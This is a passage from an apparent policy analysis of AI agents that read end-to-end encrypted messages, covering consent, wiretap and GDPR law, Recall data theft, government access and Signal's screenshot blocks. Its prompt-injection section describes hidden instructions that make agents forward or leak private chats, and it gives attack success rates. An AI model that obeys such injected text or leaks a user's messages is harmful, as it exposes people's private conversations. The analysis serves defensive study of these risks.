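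Agents that take actions create a further difficulty. Suppose Bob's agent reads the group chat on his phone and books a taxi to Chen's house for 7:15. The taxi company learns a time and an address derived from E2EE content, even if no message and no part of the model left the device. Bob would have revealed the same facts by booking the taxi himself, and nobody would call that a failure of encryption. The framework distinguishes between a participant choosing to share something and a device sending it automatically, but it has no rule for an agent that decides what to share while carrying out the participant's request.

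## Whether one participant can let an agent read everyone's messages

The conditions for combining AI with E2EE mostly concern where a message goes and what happens to it there, and they don't settle whose permission an agent needs. Bob can turn on an agent and accept its terms, but the agent will also read what everyone else in his chats wrote. Those who side with the device owner think Bob's permission is enough, because he is entitled to read everything in his chats. Critics reply that he can't consent for the others.

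### The device owner's case

If Alice sends Bob a message, he doesn't need her permission to reread it in ten years, back it up or read it aloud to his wife. She may be hurt if he forwards it, but encryption doesn't stop him. It would be odd if Bob could do all this himself but needed Alice's permission to have software look up the time of a dinner in her message.

When Bob searches a chat for "dinner", the messaging software already goes through everyone's messages, and nobody thinks he should have warned the other participants. An executive's assistant also reads mail that others sent to the executive, and someone who can't read a letter may ask a neighbor for help. The neighbor might remember the letter and gossip about it. An agent that runs on Bob's phone and keeps nothing afterward arguably intrudes less on Alice than a human helper would.

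A rule requiring Alice's permission would also give her and all of Bob's other contacts some control over his phone. Someone harassing Bob could stop his agent from translating the threats or collecting them for the police.

With at least some agents, Bob also has to grant access deliberately. Sataua (2026) explains in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that users must install OpenAI's plugin for Apple's Messages app and then grant several macOS permissions, including Accessibility and Full Disk Access. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout told Sataua that "spyware" is "a little too strong" a word for software that users knowingly turn on, but he thinks users lose many of the benefits of E2EE by giving a company this access.

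### What agents do for blind users

Some people, such as blind users, could have a strong need for an agent. Screen readers present an app's contents one item at a time, which is slow in programs designed around a visual layout. A blind user who gets stuck may have to ask a sighted person for help, and that person then sees whatever is on the screen.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents could provide this help. Eight blind people who regularly use screen readers installed a prototype called OLLA on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks, giving it instructions in ordinary language. At each step, OLLA sent GPT-5 a screenshot and the accessibility tree, carried out the action the model chose, and gave audio feedback.

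The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them, made partial progress on 34.3% and failed at the rest. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. The agents did best when a command matched one visible control, such as a font setting. They often failed when the control was hidden behind a menu or the command had several requirements.

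In interviews, participants said they wanted help without giving up control. Some asked for an agent that would explain where they were and what they could do next. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some had avoided using OLLA for banking, passwords or personal documents.

The study gives Bob's case limited support. It shows that agents can do useful work for blind people, and current models would presumably do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. But none of the 12 applications was a messenger. The closest was Outlook, where GPT-5 completed 50 of 83 commands. All eight participants could already use a computer with a screen reader, so the results don't show that anyone depends on an agent to read messages. The study also didn't include people with low vision, and it wasn't designed to cover people whose disabilities make typing or reading difficult.

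OLLA relied on screenshots and the accessibility tree, which agents can also use to read other people's messages. A simple ban on agents using these channels would also prevent the kind of help OLLA provided, and some blocking methods can interfere with screen readers.

### What the other participants lose

Alice shared her news in an encrypted chat because she expected only the chat's members to read it. If Bob uses OpenAI's plugin, she gets no request or notice, so she can't object, leave the group or decide to tell him in person next time. Freedom of the Press Foundation also complains that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has let a company's chatbot into the conversation.

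Critics also reject the comparison with screenshots. Paul Walsh, who compared the plugin to spyware, told Sataua that someone who shares a screenshot breaks a friend's trust but doesn't let a third party into the conversation. *When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, adds that an agent with standing access can search the entire written record of a relationship whenever its user asks. Alice can rely on Bob's discretion when he chooses which messages to share, but it protects her less when he doesn't choose which ones the agent reads.

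In the six-person chat, Bob's settings would override an agreement among the other five to keep agents out, and he may not realize that he has made this decision for them.

Telling people about an agent solves only part of this problem. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how one of its authors added a personalized agent called Liv to group chats, asking some people first and simply introducing Liv to others. Agreeing to Liv's presence didn't mean agreeing to what it did with people's messages. One person tested whether Liv would leak gossip and trusted it more when it refused. This was a reasonable test of what Liv would disclose in conversation, but it couldn't show where the messages went.

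The paper also covers a five-person chat in which three members each use their own agent. A single message could then go to three companies under three sets of terms.

### The norm in dispute

The two sides disagree about only two of the five parameters of contextual integrity. They disagree about whether Bob's agent adds a recipient and about the condition on which Alice shared the message.

Bob considers the agent a tool and himself the only recipient, while Alice considers the company that runs the agent's server a recipient too. They therefore disagree about whether someone who receives a message in confidence may pass it to a company without telling the sender, if the company uses it only to help the person who received it.

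Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, side with Alice. They argue that sending a message in a private channel isn't consent to having it moved into a setting with different rules on retention, training and legal access. They had reason to consider this because they had built an AI system that imitated the lead author using ten years of private messages, including messages from 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented.

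The argument against letting Bob's agent read Alice's messages is strongest when the text reaches a company that can read or keep it. If the agent runs entirely on Bob's phone and retains nothing from the message afterward, no one new receives it and no new retention rule applies. Alice could still object to some uses, such as a lasting profile of her moods, but it is hard to see what she loses when the agent looks up the time of a dinner.

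The norm may also differ from one chat to another. A client who writes to an executive probably expects an assistant to see the message, while a friend who writes to the same executive about a biopsy probably doesn't. Knodel and colleagues conclude that blanket consent doesn't account for differences like this.

Some scholars go further and treat privacy as something that can belong to a group. Knodel and colleagues cite Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, who argue that when data concerns a group, individual consent is meaningless. This idea fits a group chat fairly well, since one person's answer often reveals what another asked. But the idea doesn't explain how the group would decide when its members disagree.

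### American wiretap law

US federal law is closer to Bob's position. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, generally prohibits intercepting other people's messages. It makes an exception when one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Bob is a party, so his consent is usually enough.

About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require all parties to consent. Lawmakers wrote many of these statutes with phone taps and hidden recorders in mind, and the details vary. If one of these statutes covered Bob's agent, Bob would need permission from the other five participants.

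Timing may determine whether such a law applies. Federal appeals courts have generally held that interception means acquiring a message during transmission, and part of California's law covers reading a message in transit. An agent that searches last week's chat reads messages that have already arrived. A separate federal law, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages that a service provider stores, but it lets users authorize access to messages intended for them. An agent linked to Bob's account as an additional device is a harder case, because it receives new messages as they arrive.

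Courts also disagree about whether a company whose software processes a conversation is an outside listener or a tool. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California treated a vendor's software as an extension of the website that used it, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge there allowed callers to sue Google over AI that analyzed their customer service calls, because they had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

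Both cases involved businesses, so they don't settle what a private person may do. If courts extended the reasoning in *Ambriz* to personal agents, a provider that had no technical means to reuse messages would be legally safer than one that had only promised not to.

Other US laws give Alice little help. The US has no general federal data protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that exaggerates its encryption, as it did with Zoom, but this doesn't give Alice control over Bob's phone. In March 2025, Knodel and colleagues wrote that AI processing of end-to-end encrypted data had not yet come up in legal proceedings.

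### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies differently to Bob and to the company behind his agent. Its household exemption excludes processing that a person does for purely personal or household reasons, so Bob doesn't need a legal basis to ask an agent about dinner with friends. He would lose the exemption if he used the agent for work. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the exemption places Bob's processing outside the GDPR but doesn't authorize it.

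The GDPR's exemption for personal or household activities doesn't cover companies that provide the means for them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, took this approach to smart glasses, which can also capture people who never agreed to it. According to a summary by Europrivacy, sharing photos of friends or translating a private conversation can fall under the exemption, but producers and app providers can't pass their own obligations to users when they act as data controllers, meaning they decide why and how to process personal data.

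If the agent's provider is a controller, it needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to process Alice's message:

- **Consent** would have to come from Alice, and nobody has asked her.
- **Contract** doesn't fit either, because she has no contract with the provider.
- **Legitimate interests** is the most plausible basis. It requires the provider to weigh its interest, or Bob's, against Alice's rights and reasonable expectations.

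The other three bases, such as a legal obligation, rarely fit a personal errand.

Alice's biopsy makes this harder, because the GDPR gives health data special protection, so a legitimate interest isn't enough to process it. The usual solution is explicit consent. Read literally, though, this rule would also cause trouble for every company that hosts email, so regulators will probably look for a narrower interpretation.

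The provider might count as a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, takes roughly this view of services that process personal data to make an agent work, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. Normally the controller, who gives the instructions, carries most of the responsibility. But in a private chat the controller would be Bob, who is exempt, so it isn't clear who would owe anything to Alice. A provider that trained its models on her message would be using it for its own purposes, so it would have much more difficulty claiming to be a processor.

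Regulators have started to publish advice on agents, mostly for organizations. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists texts from the EU's data protection supervisor in November 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in January 2026, AEPD in February and Turkey's regulator in March. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) states that it does not aim to judge whether particular uses are legal.

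The British text is the most helpful to Alice. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* states that organizations must be open with the people whose information they process, even those they have no direct relationship with. It calls processing without this openness "invisible processing", which can prevent people from exercising their rights. Organizations also shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. That is hard to reconcile with giving an agent a complete chat history in case Bob has a question, although companies told the ICO that agents perform better with more context.

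EU law on the confidentiality of communications might give Alice more protection. The ePrivacy Directive prohibits outsiders from tapping or storing communications without the consent of "the users concerned". Knodel and colleagues consider it unclear whether the directive covers services like WhatsApp, although changes to EU telecoms law in December 2020 appear to have brought them within its scope. Even if the directive applies, Bob's consent alone might be enough when his own agent reads the messages.

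The EU considered a proposal to replace the directive with clearer rules. In a study for the European Parliament, *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues (2017) recommended that companies obtain meaningful consent from all end-users, such as both the sender and the receiver of an email, before analyzing what they wrote, and said that contacting someone shouldn't count as consent. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, so the question remains open.

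### When Bob has a duty of confidentiality

The law is clearer if Bob is Alice's lawyer or doctor, because he then has a duty to protect her messages. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into generative AI tools that learn from users' input. Under the opinion, boilerplate in an engagement letter isn't enough. US health privacy rules generally require a doctor's practice to have a specific contract with any outside company that handles patient information for it.

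A lawyer might overlook these duties when installing an agent to organize family photos and giving it access to the whole disk, which also contains messages from clients. A client, who isn't bound by them, may show a lawyer's messages to an agent, but sharing them with an outside company may weaken the client's right to keep them out of court.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | What it offers | Main cost |
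|---|---|---|
| The owner's consent is enough | Bob can use any tool he likes on messages he received | Alice can't find out or object |
| Notice to the group | Alice can leave or write less | Reveals something about Bob, and people may stop noticing |
| A sensitivity setting | Senders or groups can protect particular messages or chats | Works only if agents have to obey it |
| Consent of everyone | Alice gets a real veto | Rules agents out of large groups and old archives |

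The first rule is close to what happens now. It is simple and suits disabled users best, but it leaves Alice dependent on settings she can't see.

Wellyanto and colleagues call notice "the floor" and want messengers to provide it, because a messenger can notify the other participants, honor a refusal in one conversation and later withdraw an agent's access. But an agent that reads the screen or a local copy of the chat may bypass the messenger. Notice also reduces Bob's privacy, since a label saying that he uses an assistive agent could reveal a disability to everyone in the group. And if such labels became common, people might ignore them as they ignore cookie banners.

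A sensitivity setting would be more precise. Alice could mark the biopsy message, or the group could mark the whole chat, and agents would not read it. Earlier privacy signals suggest that this setting would need enforcement. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) write that Do Not Track, a browser signal that asked websites not to follow users, failed because it relied on companies to regulate themselves. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better because California law requires businesses to honor it and state attorneys general have brought cases. Agents also often pass data to other agents, so the setting would have to stay attached to the message.

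If the sender controls the setting, a harasser could mark every threat as sensitive. If the group controls it, a majority could stop a blind member from using an agent. An exception for assistive tools would help, but someone would have to decide which agents qualify.

Requiring everyone's consent protects Alice best and is the hardest rule to live with. If each of the other people in a chat of *n* agrees independently with probability *q*, the chance that Bob may use his agent is:

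$$q^{\,n-1}$$

If everyone else in a chat had to agree, and 90% of people would, Bob could use the agent in 59% of six-person chats but in fewer than 1% of 50-person chats. Consent is harder to get for old messages, because some of the people who wrote them can no longer answer. *Who are you?* reports that its lead author found confidences in the archive from friends who had since died. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore leave open whether people should have to opt in or only be able to opt out. Another option is to remove names, as they did for their own system, but this can make the messages less useful.

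Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggested a compromise years before these agents existed. They would have still required everyone's consent but considered an exception for processing that one user specifically requests, provided it didn't disproportionately affect the others and nobody used the data for anything else. Bob's question about dinner would probably qualify, particularly if the agent ran on his phone. Training a model on the chat would not qualify. Recall would be borderline, because Bob turns it on once and it then captures messages he never asked about. The exception seems fairer than any of the four rules alone, although courts would have to decide what "disproportionately" means.

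No form of group consent covers people outside the chat. Farid told the group that he had separated from his partner, so Bob's agent may read about someone who never sent a message. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues recommended that lawmakers consider protecting people whom others mention in their messages. Consent would be an awkward way to protect them, since asking Farid's former partner for permission would reveal what Farid had written.

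## Whether agents make messages easier for attackers and governments to obtain

Even if everyone in Bob's group chat approved of his agent, someone with no right to their messages might use it to get them. Security researchers disagree about how much an agent adds to the risks Bob's contacts already faced from malware and seized phones. Sceptics see it as one more program on a device that criminals and police could already break into.

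An agent could make messages easier to obtain in three ways. A feature like Recall gathers text from many apps into one store, which gives a thief a single target. An attacker can also use prompt injection, placing text where an agent will read it, to make the agent give messages away without any malware. And if a company's AI can process messages, a government may order the company to search them or hand some over.

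### One store for a thief to copy

Criminals often use infostealers, malware that copies valuable data from a computer and sends it away, sometimes within minutes. The first version of Recall made such data easier to steal. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Marc-André Moreau had recovered a password that Recall captured from a remote-access program and left in an unencrypted database. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, ran an ordinary infostealer on a PC with Microsoft's business security software. He writes that the software detected the infostealer but took over ten minutes to act, and by then "my Recall data was already long gone" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

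Those results apply only to the preview that Microsoft withdrew. Beaumont tested the encrypted redesign in April 2025 and found its security improved, according to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*. But the redesign still captured card numbers and Signal chats. Signal Desktop began blocking it a month later.

Alexander Hagenah, who wrote TotalRecall, built its 2026 successor around a weakness that the encryption doesn't address. Recall has to decrypt snapshots to show them to Bob, and the Windows process that displays them is less protected than the enclave that guards them. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that the new tool can collect screenshots and text through this process once Bob has unlocked Recall. The tool needs no administrator rights, only the ability to run under Bob's account. Hagenah also extracted some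 screenshots without Bob unlocking Recall.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying the behavior "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". In effect, Microsoft's position is that Recall can't fully defend against malware running under Bob's account. Many security engineers would agree, but Microsoft also says in its design document that Recall restricts malware "trying to ride along" when a user authenticates, which is close to what Hagenah's tool does.

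Hagenah called the enclave itself "rock solid". But that October, the security firm Doyensec published a way to run its own code inside a different Windows enclave, which guards password data for an anti-phishing feature. According to The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen* (2026), Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no real attacks. The method requires access to the process that handles Windows sign-ins. Someone with that much control of Bob's PC could more easily read his messages when he opens them.

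How much a store helps a thief depends on what else the thief could have taken. Suppose Bob's messages disappear after *d* days, Recall keeps snapshots for *s* days, and malware stays on his PC for *t* days. The thief can then read messages from a period of up to:

$$d + t \ \text{ days without Recall}, \qquad \max(d, s) + t \ \text{ days with it}$$

If messages disappear after one day, Recall keeps 90 days, and the malware leaves at once, the thief gets up to 90 days of messages instead of one. If the malware stays for a year, the thief gets up to 455 days of messages with Recall and 366 without it, a much smaller proportional difference. Recall adds almost nothing if Bob never deletes his chats and the thief can open the messenger's database. A captured Recall store is therefore most dangerous to people who use disappearing messages, who may also have the most to lose.

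The amount of stolen data once gave people a little protection, because criminals had to search through it themselves. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes Windows malware that uses several AI models to rank stolen data by how much money it could bring. A similar tool could find one embarrassing message in months of screenshots.

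Storing less data would avoid much of the problem. *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (Simões, 2026) reports that Microsoft is testing a tool similar to Recall but without the monitoring. The Recall thefts described above were researchers' tests, not crimes against users.

### Tricking an agent that already has access

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on in the same context, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarize the inbox may also follow the hidden text, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people.

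On Cryptography Engineering, Green applies the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to Siri AI. The term describes a system with three features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads and answers Bob's messages has all three, and anyone with his phone number can send it untrusted content. E2EE doesn't protect against attacks in those messages, and it removes one possible defense because the messenger's servers can't read the messages to check for attacks.

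In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious connector could make an agent leak a user's WhatsApp history through a second, legitimate connector. In another version, the attacker only had to send the user a message. Both attacks worked without breaking WhatsApp's encryption.

Criminals have used prompt injection too. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding agent, that installed an unwanted agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The attacker apparently got the publishing credentials through a weakness that the researcher Adnan Khan had described days earlier. Text in a public bug report could take over the AI system that sorted Cline's reports. There is no sign that the attack took users' messages.

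The largest public test of such attacks was a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026). In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5.1. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios it later attacked, an advantage real attackers usually lack. For the browser test, skilled human attackers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The safeguards are filters that look for injected instructions. The browser test also included a second check on the agent's actions.

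| What the agent did | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87%, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64%, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

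The coding figure is high because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests often pass tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in that row worked on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But users would face the combined system, so the combined rate is the one that matters to them.

Agents that operate a screen, the setting closest to reading a desktop messenger, have become much more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6% without safeguards. By September, 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

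Other developers' models did worse in a separate test, which used 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the competing models. They succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. These figures don't cover Siri AI, or any agent's handling of private chats in particular.

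Low rates also tend to rise as attackers adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier edition of that test. The same model's rate was 4.8% on the September edition, which added 670 attacks. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded on its first attempt 28.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while human attackers had averaged 1.0%. Newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection.

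The sceptics have good evidence of their own. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, points out that the alarming success rates in recent papers, from 42% to 98%, come mostly from retired models and the weakest model in each study. Saban tried 140 handwritten, multi-step attacks in a browser against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all of them failed. With no successes in *n* independent attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

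$$1 - 0.025^{1/n} = 1 - 0.025^{1/140} \approx 2.6\%$$

The same models failed on a coding test, where some handwritten attacks succeeded every time. Saban concludes that developers have mainly protected the browser because researchers had concentrated their attacks there. If so, how well an agent that reads private chats resists attack may depend on how much its developer has tested that use.

Even a low success rate matters when sending a message costs almost nothing. If a million recipients' agents read an injection that works 0.1% of the time, it would affect 1,000 recipients on average. The actual number could vary widely because millions of people use the same model, so an attack might fail on nearly all of their agents or succeed on a great many until the company fixes the flaw.

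### What a government could demand

If an agent sends Alice's message to a company that keeps a copy, a government can demand the copy. The social media post *I TRUST YOU BUT YOUR AI AGENT IS A SNITCH* says a friend's agent turns Signal chats into a "permanent subpoena-able record" at an AI company. "Permanent" is too strong, since most companies delete at least some data on a schedule, but a court can suspend the schedule. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the requirement lasted until September. If Bob had pasted Alice's message into an ordinary ChatGPT conversation in those months and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

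A system such as Private Cloud Compute should leave the company with no data to hand over, but a government might order it to change the system. British law allows this through technical capability notices, which are normally secret. In early 2025, news leaked that the UK had used one to demand access to encrypted iCloud data. Green argued on A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering that Apple couldn't even consider complying, because one country would then control Apple's security worldwide and others would want the same access. The first options he listed were hiring lawyers and shutting down iCloud's end-to-end encryption. That February, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in the UK.

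Green is more worried about orders to search. In *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, he asks whom an AI agent really works for, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The UK and the EU have debated laws that would require companies to scan private messages for illegal content.
2. Software can find known images of child sexual abuse without AI. Finding new images, attempts to groom children or hate speech requires AI that can interpret private data.
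3. These plans had stalled partly because such AI is hard to build and companies resisted building it.
4. Companies are now building agents that can do all this, for reasons of their own.
5. Once an agent is on Bob's phone, the remaining question is who may give it instructions. A government could ask whether Bob seems to be cheating on his taxes and receive only the answer.

By this argument, running the model on Bob's phone doesn't protect him. Confidential computing doesn't either, because it doesn't determine what the model looks for. Green added in June 2026 that a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy differ mainly in their prompting, and perhaps in some extra training.

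The dispute over client-side scanning, which means checking messages or files on a device for illegal content, already raised part of this question. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos with a list of known abuse images as iPhones uploaded them to iCloud. Apple would have reviewed accounts with enough matches and reported confirmed cases. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other material to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

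An agent is far more flexible than such a scanner, since nobody has to compile a list and changing the target may take only a new sentence in its instructions. But Apple designed its scanner to report people, whereas Bob's agent normally gives its answers to Bob. To make the agent report on Bob, the company behind it would have to let someone else give it instructions and receive the results. Green argues persuasively that this would take little work, but doesn't show that a government could do it without the company's help.

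The politics have also shifted somewhat since he wrote. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed orders to detect abuse material and grooming even in encrypted chats. In November 2023, the European Parliament took the position that such orders shouldn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped mandatory scanning from its own position in November 2025. It preferred to let companies keep scanning voluntarily and have the Commission reconsider an obligation later. Neither position would directly force an encrypted messenger to scan, but the two institutions still had to negotiate a final text at the start of 2026.

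The UK has gone further. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find some illegal content, but in 2023 the government said Ofcom would do so only once this was technically feasible. Green's description of Ofcom's existing rules as more or less requiring encrypted messengers to detect crimes therefore seems overstated. However, capable agents could make the feasibility condition easier to meet, which supports Green's main point.

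Agents could also weaken a defense that companies have used in court. When the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone in 2016, Apple objected partly because it would have to write new software. A court might consider the burden smaller if the phone already had an agent that could search its owner's messages. In the US, the constitutional limits on government searches would still apply, but Green notes that they don't stop a company from choosing to search for crimes and reporting what it finds.

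A search by an agent would also affect many innocent people. Suppose one message in a million is illegal, and an agent catches 99% of illegal messages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. These rates are invented, but they give:

$$\Pr[\text{illegal} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.1\%$$

About 999 of every 1,000 flagged messages would be legal, so such a search would expose mostly innocent conversations, even if a government called it private because police see only flagged messages.

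### Spyware and seized phones

The sceptics' best reply is that attackers and governments do not need AI agents to obtain messages, because existing malware works on devices without them. In 2019, WhatsApp found that Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, had targeted about 1,400 of its users. Cheaper malware is capable too. In *How a leaked builder of XWorm turned a remote access trojan*, Paganini (2026) writes that the security firm Netskope tracks four versions of one program, with 46 plugins and new tools for location, audio and live control of a browser. Microsoft has described infostealer campaigns since late 2025 that take passwords, login sessions and stored keys from Macs.

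Police can also obtain messages without an agent. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) describes a court case in which the FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from a suspect's iPhone. The iPhone had kept them in its notification database, which Signal doesn't control. Techlore later reported that Apple fixed this in iOS 26.4.2, even for notifications that arrived before the update.

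The case shows that a government could read deleted messages without AI, but it also supports Signal's argument that copies made by the operating system can break a messaging app's promises. Agents may create more such copies. Apple's fix removed leftover data that was of no use to the user, whereas Recall keeps its copies because users want to search them.

The sceptics' reply is weaker against prompt injection, which requires neither expensive research into flaws in phones, as Pegasus did, nor physical access, as seizing a phone does. It could also expose the chats of someone whose phone is up to date and free of malware. This makes it the strongest reason to think that agents add a new kind of risk, although an attacker still has to find text that works on the particular agent.

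As sceptics point out, few documented thefts of encrypted chats have involved agents, but it is unclear what follows from this. Siri AI came out only in September 2026, and Gemini's automatic reading of the screen is less than a year older. A theft by prompt injection may also leave little trace, because the agent uses permissions that Bob gave it and the messenger detects nothing unusual. If Bob's agent sends a stranger a summary of his chats, an investigator would need the agent's logs to tell whether an attacker caused it, Bob asked for it, or the agent overshared on its own.

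### The incident data that would settle it

Investigators of malware infections could record which files attackers stole and whether Recall's store gave them any messages that the messenger had already deleted. This would measure what attackers gained from the store beyond what the messenger's own files held. Counting all infected computers with Recall would not measure this, because malware might have copied the same messages from the messenger's files.

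To measure the risk from prompt injection, companies would need to report how many confirmed cases there were of an agent disclosing messages and how many sessions involved reading private chats. Ten thefts in ten thousand sessions would indicate a much higher risk than ten in ten billion. Companies would also have to say how they look for such cases, since a company that never checks will report none.

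Companies' transparency reports could count government demands for stored agent data separately from government orders to change what an agent looks for. Secrecy rules may prevent companies from disclosing how many such orders they receive. In that case, a low public count would be weak evidence that governments aren't issuing them.

The quantity in dispute is the difference an agent makes on otherwise similar devices:

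$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{messages obtained} \mid \text{agent}] - \Pr[\text{messages obtained} \mid \text{no agent}]$$

Apple's Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU, so researchers could compare changes in thefts from recent iPhones there with changes in similar countries that have it. This would be better than comparing people who switch on agents with people who don't, because those two groups probably differ in their habits and in how attractive they are as targets. However, such thefts may be too rare to show a clear difference.

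A careful audit could also support the sceptics. If investigators examined 3,000 representative, well-logged thefts of encrypted chats and found that none involved an agent, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. But if even a few percent involved agents on devices without malware, it would be hard to argue that agents only repeat an old endpoint problem.

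## Whether messengers and users can shut agents out

Signal began blocking agents without waiting for better evidence of thefts. Apple now lets people exclude apps from Siri AI, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, lets developers refuse its phone agent. Signal wants app developers to decide whether to block agents, while Apple and Google mostly leave that decision to the device owner. In either case, a block works only if the operating system enforces it.

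### Signal's block on Windows

A Windows program can flag its window so that Windows leaves it out of screen captures. Film and television apps use the flag to prevent copying. Signal Desktop has set it by default on Windows 11 since May 2025. jlund quotes Microsoft's promise to developers that content with the flag "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". The chat looks normal on Bob's monitor, but a screenshot of it comes out blank.

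The flag therefore also stops installed agents that work from screenshots. It doesn't cover the accessibility interface, so an agent that uses both, as the OLLA prototype did, could still read the chat's text.

Bob can turn the block off in Signal's privacy settings after confirming a warning. Signal's help page advises people to switch off Recall first, or to add Signal to the apps that Recall filters out. The filter is more precise because it stops Recall from capturing Signal while still allowing ordinary screenshots, but Bob has to set it up himself.

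### Signal's blocks on phones

On iOS 27, Signal's Block Siri AI setting is on by default and blocks every screenshot of the app, including the thumbnail shown when someone switches between apps. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) tried taking a screenshot and got only Signal's logo on a white background.

The Android app instead waits until it detects an assistant's request to read the screen. It then turns on an older setting, Screen security, which blocks all screenshots until the user turns it off. According to the anoni.net community's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), the block isn't always on because Signal can't reliably detect failed screenshot attempts on many Android phones other than Google's Pixels. With a permanent block, screenshots would fail without explanation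 and confuse people.

When Screen security comes on automatically, users see a prompt that lets them turn it off. According to Signal's published code, the prompt then doesn't reappear for 90 days. People who don't want to depend on detection can turn on Screen security themselves.

Screen security also has an advantage over the Windows flag because Android's standard interface for assistants withholds a protected window's text as well as its image. This should also block Gemini's option to take text directly from the screen, but not an agent that uses the accessibility interface.

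### Why Macs have no equivalent

Signal found no function in macOS that reliably blocks screenshots. macOS can protect a window from continuous recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Whittaker attributes this to operating system makers, who she says don't let developers restrict AI access without drastically damaging the rest of the app.

Signal recommends that macOS 27 users add Signal to Siri's Excluded Apps list. That should keep Siri AI out of their Signal chats, but it doesn't restrict installed agents such as Muse or OpenAI's plugin for Messages. Only the macOS permissions for screen recording, accessibility and disk access restrict those.

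### Which routes remain open

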